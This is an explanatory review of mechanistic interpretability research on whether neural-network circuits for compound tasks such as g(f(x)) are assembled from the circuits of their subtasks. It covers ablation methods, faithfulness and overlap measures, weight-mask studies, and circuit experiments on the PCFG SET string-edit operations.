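# Whether circuits for compositional tasks are assembled from subtask circuits

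## What it would mean for a circuit to be assembled from smaller ones

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A circuit, one of the field's central objects, is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task when researchers disable the rest. Most studies have looked for circuits one task at a time, but many tasks combine simpler ones. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compute expressions such as (61 − 45) × 45, which takes a subtraction and then a multiplication. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) used string edits that can be chained in the same way, such as reversing a string or shifting its first symbol to the end.

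A single operation of this sort is a primitive task, and a task that combines several is a compound task. If f is the first step and g the second, the compound task is to compute g(f(x)), and f(x) is the intermediate result. The question is whether the circuit for g(f(x)) consists of the circuits for f and for g.

Much of the promise of circuit analysis depends on whether circuits are assembled from smaller ones. If every task had an unrelated circuit, a full catalogue of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give some reason to hope otherwise in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, where they found that two superficially unrelated language tasks share about 78% of their most important attention heads. But sharing heads between separate tasks is not composition, which requires one task's output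 to become the other's input.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a stack of layers that all communicate through one channel, the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

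Every head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. One run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass.

Components add their outputs to a common stream, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect an MLP in layer 9. Researchers therefore draw connections between layers that are not neighbours. Within a pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A component in layer 3 cannot use a result that layer 7 computes in the same pass, which matters a good deal for compound tasks.

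### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Studies define components differently. A component can be an attention head, a neuron, a single activation (a number the network computes on a given input), a weight (a number the network learned in training) or a connection between two units. In each case, one can write a circuit as a mask, a list with a one for each component that stays and a zero for each of the others.

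To test a mask, researchers ablate everything outside it. They set weights to zero and replace activations with an uninformative value, which can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a corrupted input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for a singular one. Components outside the circuit get their values from the singular sentence. If the model still predicts "are", the circuit carries the information about number. The choice of replacement matters because zeros can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and it may then fail even if the missing component was unimportant.

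Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's. Hanna and colleagues put it on a common scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ is its score on corrupted inputs, and m is the circuit's score. On verb agreement, GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI language model) scores 0.16 on clean inputs and −0.16 on corrupted ones, so a circuit that scored 0.12 would have a faithfulness of 0.28/0.32, or about 0.88. Other studies compare the circuit's output distribution directly with the full model's, or count how often the circuit produces the right answer.

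Researchers also want a circuit to be minimal, with no idle parts, and complete, with no working parts missing. Completeness is much harder to check, and Mondorf and colleagues say their method does not guarantee it. This is a problem here because if the circuit for f lacks some of the parts that compute f, those parts may later be mistaken for parts specific to the compound task.

### Two ways of finding a circuit

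One approach trains the mask. The aim is a mask m over N components that keeps the task loss L (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) low and has few ones in it:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; L(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The term ‖m‖₁ counts the ones in the mask, and λ sets the penalty for each component kept. With a thousand components there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, far too many to try. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, cannot be used directly because it makes small changes, and each entry of the mask must be either zero or one.

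Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, got round this while looking for ways to shrink networks. They gave each weight a real number s and used σ(βs) as a soft mask value, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from zero to one. The factor β starts at 1 and grows exponentially during training. At β = 1, a weight with s = 0.5 has a mask value of about 0.62 and one with s = −0.5 has about 0.38, so both are partly on and training can still move either of them. At β = 10 the values are 0.993 and 0.007. By β = 200 the curve is effectively a step, so positive s keeps the weight and negative s removes it. This method avoids the noise that some earlier methods introduced into training by drawing a random mask at every pass.

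Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together. For circuit finding the network has to stay as it is, so researchers freeze the weights and train only s. Mondorf and colleagues also moved the mask from weights to activations. During training each activation z becomes a blend,

$$\sigma(\beta s)\, z + (1 - \sigma(\beta s))\, \tilde z$$

where z̃ is its ablation value, and the loss measures how far the masked model's output distribution lies from the full model's. The price λ makes a large difference. For the task of copying a string, their highest setting kept 2% of activations and gave a faithfulness of 0.23 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), while their lowest kept 30% and gave 0.999. How big "the" circuit for a task is, in other words, is partly the researcher's decision.

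The other approach scores each connection and keeps those with the highest scores. Activation patching measures a connection's score directly by replacing its value with the value from the corrupted input, running the model, and checking how much the output changes. This takes a lot of compute because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes. These estimates can be wrong for larger changes. If the loss is flat at the clean input, a connection gets a score near zero even when replacing its value would change the answer.

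Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several inputs on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The first factor is the difference between component u's corrupted and clean outputs. The second is the average sensitivity of the loss to the input of component v. Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted token vectors, and m is now the number of steps. Five steps were enough in their tests. They then built the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the connection with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. Taking absolute values keeps connections that work against the right answer, since those are part of the model's behaviour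 too.

A learned mask evaluates components together. Attribution scores them one at a time, so two components that can replace each other may both get low scores even though the task needs at least one of them.

### Four possible answers

C_f and C_g are the circuits of the two primitive tasks, C is the circuit of the compound task, and U is the union circuit, which contains every component in C_f, C_g or both.

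The simplest possibility is that C equals U: the network does the compound task with exactly the parts it uses for the steps. Or C may contain all of U plus bridge components that neither primitive task needs. These might carry the intermediate result to where g's circuit can use it, or track which operation comes first. A third possibility is partial reuse, where C includes some but not all of U. That would be unsurprising even in a modular network, because part of C_f presumably turns f(x) into output tokens, and the compound task doesn't require outputting f(x). Finally, C may be a separate circuit. A network that had memorised the compound answers, or had found a shortcut from x to g(f(x)), would not need the circuits for the steps.

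| Answer | How much of C lies in U | U alone on the compound task | Selective ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact union | All of it | Works | Removing C_f or C_g damages its own task and the compound task |
| Union plus bridge | Most of it | Fails | Removing the bridge damages only the compound task |
| Partial reuse | Some of it | Fails | Removing the reused part damages both; removing the unused part damages only a primitive task |
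| Separate circuit | No more than for unrelated tasks | Fails | Removing parts of U that lie outside C leaves the compound task intact |

These are idealised cases, and a real circuit can easily have both bridge components and unused parts of U.

### Measuring overlap

Coverage is the share of the compound circuit C that lies inside the union U, |C ∩ U| / |C|. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, define the bridge fraction as the remaining share, |C \ U| / |C|. Coverage ignores any part of U that lies outside C, so a union containing the whole network would cover any circuit perfectly. The size of U therefore has to be reported too.

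Two symmetric measures are also common. Intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number in at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides the same count by the size of the smaller circuit, so it equals 1 whenever the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger.

Suppose the circuit for f has 100 components, the circuit for g has 120, and they share 40. Their union then has 100 + 120 − 40 = 180 components, their IoU is 40/180, or about 0.22, and their IoM is 40/100, or 0.4. If the compound circuit has 200 components, of which 150 are in the union, coverage is 150/200, or 0.75, and the bridge fraction is 50/200, or 0.25. The compound circuit does not use the other 30 components of the union.

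If the compound circuit's 200 components were drawn at random, 18% of them, or 36, would fall in the union, give or take about five, so chance can't explain an overlap of 150. But beating chance is weak evidence that the compound circuit reuses the circuits for f and g in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, apparently because every task needs much of the same general machinery. If the union of two irrelevant circuits also covered 140 of the 200 components, an overlap of 150 would tell us very little about f and g. Such a mismatched union is therefore a better baseline than chance, and Sheng and Fu use one alongside random sets of the same size.

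Overlap also predicts function poorly in the middle of its range. Hanna and colleagues compared a GPT-2 small circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The IoU of their heads and MLPs was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. IoU is symmetric, so it cannot account for this difference. Low overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits that differed in structure but did the same computation.

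### Running the union and breaking it

A more direct test is to keep U, ablate everything else, and give the model the compound task. Good accuracy means that the parts of the two primitive circuits suffice, provided that random and mismatched sets of the same size do worse. Accuracy can be good even when coverage is low, because a network may have more than one route to an answer and an extraction method usually finds only one. Failure is harder to interpret, because three of the four answers predict it and a poor choice of ablation values could also cause it.

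A test of composition has to measure performance on the compound task. *CircuitTree* (2026) points out that earlier composition results counted a merged circuit as a success if it still performed the individual tasks. Passing that test shows that two circuits can operate side by side without disrupting each other, which is a weaker property than computing g(f(x)).

Selective ablation distinguishes between answers that the union test cannot tell apart. If removing the 50 bridge components from the invented network sharply lowers accuracy on the compound task but not on f or g, then only the compound task needs them. Sheng and Fu report this pattern for short logic proofs. Removing the 30 unused components should lower accuracy on f or g but not on the compound task. Removing the components that C shares with C_f should lower accuracy on both f and the compound task.

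That last result needs a control, because a component that every task depends on would produce it too. As a control, Li and Subramani split a pair of circuits into the shared part and the two exclusive parts, ablate each part separately, and measure the damage to other tasks as well as to the target. For an exclusive part, they also compare the damage with that from ablating a random set with the same number of components of each type.

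Two tasks reuse a component in the full sense only if it does the same computation in both. Showing that both tasks need the component does not establish this. To test for it, researchers can move the component's activation from a run on one task into a run on the other and check whether the output changes as it should if the activation had the same meaning in both.

### Why a union of masks is not function composition

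Taking the union of two masks is an element-by-element OR: a component stays if either mask keeps it. The order of the masks doesn't affect which components stay, but the order in which functions are applied usually affects the result. Reversing ABC gives CBA, and then shifting the first symbol to the end gives BAC. Shifting first gives BCA, and then reversing gives ACB. The union of the "reverse" and "shift" circuits contains the same components in both cases, so the mask doesn't specify which operation comes first. (With average-value ablation, Mondorf and colleagues' union does depend on the order of the two circuits, but only because components outside it take their averages from the first circuit's task.) A network that gets the order right must do so by processing the instruction in its input, and the components that handle two-part instructions may well lie outside both primitive circuits.

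Depth is a further obstacle. Suppose f's circuit is in layers 5 to 8 and g's is in layers 2 to 4. Each works on its own task, but in a single forward pass g's components have already run before f(x) is computed, and no choice of mask can send f(x) back to them. The network would have to either contain a second copy of g's circuit in its later layers, a possibility that researchers have examined in two-step lookups of facts, or output f(x) as a token and process it on the next pass. Even if f's layers came before g's, g's circuit normally takes token vectors as input, and f's components may leave f(x) in the residual stream in a different form.

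*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracts separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication from one trained network and composes them from outside the network to compute a(a + b). The experimenters ran the addition subnetwork first, thresholded its output to get a clean a + b, and fed that and the original a into the multiplication subnetwork. They therefore supplied the order of operations, the transfer of the intermediate result and the number format. A network that does a compound task in one pass has to provide all three itself, with components that may belong to neither subtask circuit.

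## Early weight-mask experiments: finding the steps inside a trained network

Two studies addressed this question before most of the work on language-model circuits. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) found that networks tend to keep different operations apart but rarely reuse the same weights for the same operation. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) found that networks trained only on a compound task often contain separable parts for its steps. Both studies used networks much smaller than today's language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers kept much of the experimental design.

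Both groups froze a trained network and learned a mask over its individual weights. Their "subnetworks" or "modules" are therefore circuits whose components are weights. Csordás and colleagues chose weights over neurons because two tasks can share a neuron that does little more than carry their signals, while using different weights to compute.

### Addition and multiplication in one network

To learn a mask, Csordás and colleagues gave each weight a number l and kept the weight with probability σ(l), which started at 0.9. They sampled a new mask on every pass, so each weight was either fully present or absent, whereas a fractional mask could have rescaled the weights and changed what the network computed. At the end, they kept the weights whose probability was above one half. They set the penalty on kept weights by first training a mask on the whole task, raising the penalty until accuracy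 began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

The weight-mask experiments tested networks for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses weights if it uses the same ones each time it performs the same function. A network can have either property without the other.

The test of specialisation was a network that adds or multiplies two two-digit numbers, modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output units, and an extra input specifies which one to perform. After training the network to near-perfect accuracy, the researchers trained one mask on the additions alone and another on the multiplications alone. They then tried each mask on both operations, and also inverted it, which removes the circuit and keeps everything else. For a feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, the average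 accuracies over ten runs were:

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition circuit only | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition circuit | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication circuit only | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication circuit | 20% | 17% |

The second and fourth rows look like a clean separation. With only the addition circuit in place, the network added even when the input specified multiplication. The separation is less clean with the inverted masks. The network could still mostly multiply without the addition circuit, but it could not add without the multiplication circuit, which has 3.8 times as many weights and evidently includes many that addition needs. Sharing was heaviest in the input and output layers. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps, removing either circuit ruined both operations.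 Csordás and colleagues concluded that there is some bias towards specialisation but that the separation is limited.

To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, although one could have served both, since the operation is identical and the numbers come from the same range. Removing the circuit for the first sum from the feedforward network cut accuracy on that sum to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. In the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%.

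The researchers also tested whether their method could detect sharing. They took a trained network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which made the two pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. The method can therefore detect reuse, which makes the lack of reuse it found in ordinary networks more believable.

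When the researchers removed one sum's circuit from the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers intact, the network was still around 90% accurate on both sums. It seems to contain several subnetworks that can each compute the sum whose circuit was removed, and the mask had found one of them.

Csordás and colleagues suggested that a network learns addition twice because routing is the difficult part. To use one adder for both a + b and c + d, a network must bring c and d to where a and b normally arrive, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that transform the data, so learning a second adder may be easier. The researchers doubted that attention would solve the problem. A transformer can apply one layer's weights at several positions at once, so a single multiplier could serve both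 products in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication must run in a later layer, which has its own weights.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The same paper then covers tasks with a more obviously compositional structure. SCAN is a dataset of short commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions, here JUMP JUMP. Its standard splits withhold certain combinations from training. In the split for "jump", the training set contains "jump" on its own and other verbs in combinations, and the test set contains "jump" in combinations. Ordinary networks were known to do badly on such splits.

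That failure could have two causes. A network might learn the right general procedure but not learn that "jump" is a verb like the others, because the word appears only in isolation in the training data. Or it might never learn a general procedure. To tell these apart, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a small transformer on a random sample of all the commands, which included every kind of combination, so that the networks could handle them. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the restricted training set, and tested the masked network on the withheld combinations.

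Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell steeply for both architectures, although masks trained on the full range of commands did well. If a single set of rules handled every verb, the restricted training set would have required all of those rules, so the mask would have kept them and accuracy should have stayed high. In the LSTM trained with the "jump" split, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights that lead to the action JUMP. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise patterns that call for a JUMP rather than a rule that applies to any verb.

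They found the same thing in the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems in text form. They trained transformers separately on five kinds of problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations, using easy, medium and hard examples. They learned a mask on the easy examples and tested the masked network on the hard ones. Accuracy dropped in every case, so the hard problems depended on weights that the easy ones did not need, even though both follow the same mathematical rules. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard set may contain some easy problems.

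I would be wrong to read these drops as proof that nothing was reused.

The penalty removes any weight that isn't needed for the restricted training set, and no example in that set needs a connection from "jump" to whatever handles "twice". A network with a general circuit for "twice" and a few connecting weights for each verb would therefore also fail the test. The masked networks did clearly better on the withheld combinations than networks trained from scratch on the restricted set, so something general had survived the masking. The results rule out complete reuse but are compatible with partial reuse plus a bridge.

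### Structural compositionality: "inside" and "contact"

Lepori and colleagues specified a task's steps in advance. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a complex task into subroutines, implements each modularly, and combines the results. They contrast this with a network that matches each new input to stored templates and never separates the steps.

Their tasks are odd-one-out puzzles. In one of them, most of the images show a shape that lies inside another shape and touches it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. The rule has two parts, "inside" and "contact". The network trains only on puzzles that combine them, and nothing in the training marks them as separate.

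The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Train the network on the compound rule and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask on puzzles that depend only on "inside", using continuous sparsification.
3. Test the resulting subnetwork on "inside" puzzles and on "contact" puzzles.
4. Remove that subnetwork from the full network and test what remains on both kinds of puzzle.
5. Repeat the procedure with "contact" as the target.

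In a structurally compositional network, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on "inside" than on "contact", and the network without it should show the reverse. A template-matching network has no separate "inside" part to remove, so damaging one skill should also damage the other. The removal test is more informative than testing the subnetwork alone. Training rewarded the mask for solving "inside" puzzles, so its success on them is expected, but did not reward it for leaving "contact" intact in the weights outside the mask.

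Lepori and colleagues ran their vision experiments on ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, two standard image-recognition networks. They also tried a vision transformer but left it out of the analysis because it failed to learn the tasks. For language, they used BERT-Small, a small transformer, on puzzles about grammatical agreement.

Many of the results, though by no means all, fitted the modular prediction. One of the mixed cases combined "contact" with "number", a rule about how many shapes an image contains. "Contact" behaved like a module, while the computation of "number" was spread through the network. A network can therefore be modular for one step of a task and not for the other, a difference that would be lost if the whole network were simply classed as compositional or not.

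Pretraining, which means training on a large general dataset before the task itself, made modular structure more consistent in the language model but not in the vision models. This is relevant to current language models, which are all extensively pretrained, but one small BERT is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Does a trained mask find a function or create one?

Choosing which weights to keep is a powerful form of learning. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks with random, untrained weights. The masks alone brought accuracy to 86% on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about 10% for guessing on either test. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched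 a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a standard large-scale test of image recognition. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found subnetworks of a one-layer random transformer that could translate between languages.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good at a task, and there are S subnetworks, then the probability that none of them is good is roughly

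$$(1-q)^S$$

A network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, or about 10³⁰¹. Even if q were 10⁻²⁰⁰, a good one would almost certainly exist. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they are not, so this is more an intuition than a proof. A mask that solves "inside" puzzles might therefore be a new detector that the search assembled from available weights, and the original network might never have computed "inside" at all.

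As a control, Lepori and colleagues ran the same procedure on randomly initialised networks, which cannot contain a learned "inside" subroutine. Where the trained network shows a larger effect than the random one, mask training alone does not account for the difference. For ResNet50 on the "inside" and "contact" task, the removal results did not differ from those of random networks, so the standard illustration of the method is not evidence of modularity in that architecture.

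The comparison with random networks matters more because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask-training settings that gave the largest gap between the two subroutines after removal. This is a reasonable way to find modules if they exist, but it also favours the hypothesis. The comparison corrects for this only to the extent that the search for masks in the random networks is equally generous.

Comparison with random networks also cannot show that a trained network uses the circuit a mask finds. A trained vision network has edge and shape detectors whether or not it breaks its task into steps. A mask could combine those detectors into a "contact" circuit that the network never uses, and a random network would do worse because it has no such detectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls comparison with randomised networks a low bar.

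*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends harder comparisons, such as with partly trained versions of the same network or versions with a single block reset to random values. None of these comparisons removes the problem of redundant mechanisms, which the double-addition networks apparently had.

Csordás and colleagues used a different test of the objection that masking changes the network's computation. They applied the learned mask to only half of the layers and left the others whole. If masking had changed the computation, the unmasked layers presumably could not have used the signals from the masked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every configuration. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task, and a smaller version did not have the problem. They also note that the masked networks only ever had to do part of what the full network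 had already learned, so the easiest solution was to keep the existing computation.

Another way to limit the danger is to give the mask less freedom. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) measured how many bits it takes to specify a probe, a small model trained to read a property from a network. For any given number of bits, masks were more accurate than the multilayer probes researchers had been using. This supports the view that masks draw on what is already in the network, although a mask over millions of weights can still hold a lot of information.

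The most direct evidence that masks do not create arbitrary functions comes from failed searches. In a follow-up, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) learned masks over the neurons of a single attention or MLP block to find a circuit whose outputs grouped inputs by the value of an intermediate variable. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113. This equals (a + b)(a − b), so the network could have computed it either way. They found circuits for a² and −b² with near-perfect accuracy, but none for a + b or a − b.

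In a second network, trained on a² + b, the researchers searched for a circuit that computes b², which the task does not require. The resulting circuit distinguished the values of b² with 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A linear probe read b² out of the same network with 100% accuracy, since b² follows from b and b is in the input. The mask was therefore much less prone to false positives than the probe, at least when restricted to whole neurons in one block. Removing this failed circuit still destroyed the network's performance, which is a good reason not to treat damage from ablation as proof that a circuit computes the quantity it is labeled with.

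### How both studies can be right

The April 2026 paper *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* still cites the two studies together as mixed evidence on modularity.

 

The underwater-navigation paper's description is fair but incomplete, and the studies disagree less than it suggests because they looked for different things. Csordás and colleagues divided the data into easy and hard problems, or into commands with and without certain combinations, and asked whether the weights that handle one portion also handle another. Lepori and colleagues divided the task into named subroutines and asked whether each has its own weights. A network could pass Lepori's test but fail Csordás's if it had separate circuits for "inside" and "contact" but kept duplicates of either for different kinds of image.

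*Break It Down* mostly provides evidence of what the earlier paper calls specialisation, which Csordás and colleagues had also found in their arithmetic networks. The odd-one-out experiments do not directly test reuse, which is the disputed property. Csordás and colleagues make the similar point that a network can solve a task compositionally without using the same module for every occurrence of a function.

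The circuit-probing follow-up did test reuse, in a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks use the variable *a* modulo 29. The first also uses *b* modulo 31, and the second uses *c* modulo 23. Removing the circuit for *a* left accuracy below 4% on both tasks, whichever task the researchers had used to find it. Removing the circuit for *b* left accuracy at 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, and removing the circuit for *c* left it at 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second. One would expect this pattern if the network computes the shared variable once and the others separately, although a fall from full accuracy to 28% on a task that doesn't use *b* is large if the circuits are separate. The arithmetic experiment also lacked a comparison with random sets of neurons. Lepori and colleagues did include one for GPT-2 small, where removing a circuit for grammatical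 number impaired verb agreement and removing random sets of the same size did not.

Here the shared variable came from the same input position in both tasks, so the network did not have to solve a routing problem. In the double-addition networks, the two pairs arrived at different inputs, and there was no reuse. Together, these results fit Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

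Later work has also questioned whether single weights or neurons are the right units for finding modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied subspaces, which are sets of directions that each combine the activity of many neurons. They found clear modularity in the subspaces of vision models, language models and recurrent networks, including recurrent networks that had seemed to lack it. Overlapping weights are therefore weaker evidence that a network has no modules. However, this is again evidence of specialisation, and it does not show whether a network uses one subspace for the same operation in different tasks.

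Researchers have since used masks to look for the ability to generalise. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that an ordinary transformer contains a subnetwork that handles new combinations. It trains the mask on those combinations, which Csordás and colleagues had kept out of mask training. This design can reveal an ability that the rest of the network obscures, but it is also more open to the objection that the mask has learned the task.

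Neither of the two original studies tested composition in the sense of g(f(x)). "Inside" and "contact" are both properties of the same image, and neither needs the other's output, so a network can compute them in parallel and combine the answers at the end. Adding and multiplying were alternatives that the network never had to chain. SCAN commands do have nested structure, but the masks there correspond to portions of the dataset rather than individual operations. A closer test needs operations that a network can perform alone or in sequence, with a circuit for each, as in the string edits that Mondorf and colleagues studied.

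## String edits: ten operations and the unions of their circuits

The string edits belong to PCFG SET, an artificial translation task. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, designed it to test whether networks can recombine familiar parts. Each input names one or more operations and the strings they apply to, and the correct output is the resulting string. Six of the ten operations take a single string:

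| Operation | Output for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings separated by a comma. For the input A B , C D, append gives A B C D, prepend gives C D A B, remove_first gives C D and remove_second gives A B.

An expression can nest these operations to any depth. For example, evaluating "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means swapping F G H to get H G F, repeating I J to get I J I J, and joining the results to get H G F I J I J. Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 expressions whose lengths and nesting depths resemble those of English sentences. The expressions contain about five operations on average and 35 at most. To discourage memorisation, they used 520 different symbols, limited each string to five symbols and never used the same string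 twice.

Data like this rewards a compositional solution but does not guarantee one. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a network may learn a common pair of operations as a single chunk, without computing each separately. The transformer they trained got 92% of test expressions exactly right. They then removed four pairs from the training data, such as swap applied to the result of repeat, but kept the individual operations in other combinations. A transformer trained on the remaining data correctly answered only 72% of the expressions containing those pairs.

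They also had the transformer evaluate expressions one operation at a time, feeding each answer back in as the next string. The final answer matched its answer to the whole expression only 54% of the time. Unfamiliar inputs may explain some of the mismatches, since this procedure can produce strings of more than five symbols. Still, it would be rash to assume that a model trained on PCFG SET computes f(x) on its way to g(f(x)).

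### The model and its ten masks

Mondorf and colleagues trained their own model on this dataset, an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million weights. Six encoder layers process the whole expression, and six decoder layers produce the output one token at a time. Each decoder layer has an extra attention module, cross-attention, that brings in information from the encoder. The training set had about 83,000 expressions, both single operations and combinations. The trained model got 87.8% of the standard test set exactly right. Its accuracy on isolated operations ranged from 83% for prepend to 100% for copy, and was at least 94% on all six one-string operations.

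The researchers then froze the weights and learned a mask for each operation from 16,000 examples, keeping another 4,000 for testing. Each of the 30 attention modules and MLPs adds 512 numbers to the residual stream, and these 15,360 numbers are the components. The mask is the same at every token position, so a circuit keeps or ablates an activation across the whole string. Each ablated activation takes its average value over examples of the circuit's own operation, so the copy circuit uses averages from copy examples.

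The examples for each operation use only that operation, but they can apply it more than once. For example, the remove_first data includes expressions such as "remove_first remove_first A , B , B A". The masks therefore had to handle some nesting of a single operation.

Mondorf and colleagues first tested the method on networks whose circuits they already knew. They used Tracr, a compiler that converts a written program into transformer weights, to build small networks for copy, echo, reverse and swap on strings of four symbols. The masks recovered every neuron of the copy, reverse and swap programs. All the results below come from the trained 58-million-weight model, although *CircuitTree* wrongly describes the string-edit experiments as limited to compiled toy models.

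Faithfulness here is one minus the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{2\log 2}\Big[ D_{KL}(y^{m} \,\|\, \bar y) + D_{KL}(y^{M} \,\|\, \bar y) \Big]$$

Here, yᵐ is the circuit's distribution over the next token, yᴹ is the full model's, ȳ is the average of the two, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. F is 1 if the circuit's and the model's distributions are identical and 0 if they put all their probability on different tokens.

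Intermediate values of F can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 100% as the next token, while the circuit gives C 40% and A 60%. F is then about 0.60, even though the circuit's most likely token, A, is wrong. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also report exact match, which requires every token of the output to be right.

### What each circuit can do

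All ten circuits are faithful on their own operation, with scores from 0.94 to 0.96 for the one-string operations and from 0.90 to 0.99 for the others. Their exact-match accuracy is somewhat lower than the full model's, and the largest drops, about ten percentage points, are on append and prepend. The circuits also do not depend on the random seed; five training runs for prepend all produced the same mask.

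The copy circuit is the smallest, with 13% of the activations. Echo has 15%, and reverse, swap, shift and remove_second each have about 16%. Repeat has 20%, remove_first 28%, append 34% and prepend 39%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the network, but much of the apparent difference in complexity could come from the penalty on kept activations used to train the masks. This penalty was ten times smaller for all four two-string masks than for the one-string masks. When they tried the smaller penalty on repeat, its circuit grew from 20% to 32% of the activations, nearly the size of the append circuit.

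The next test was to run each circuit on the other operations. For the one-string operations, exact match was as follows:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
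| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The echo, repeat and swap circuits can all copy to some extent, but the copy circuit cannot do their tasks. This makes sense if those operations involve copying plus something else. Among the two-string operations, the prepend circuit got 88% on remove_second, 64% on append and 41% on remove_first. It is also the largest circuit, with 39% of the activations, so it is likely to include useful parts for many tasks.

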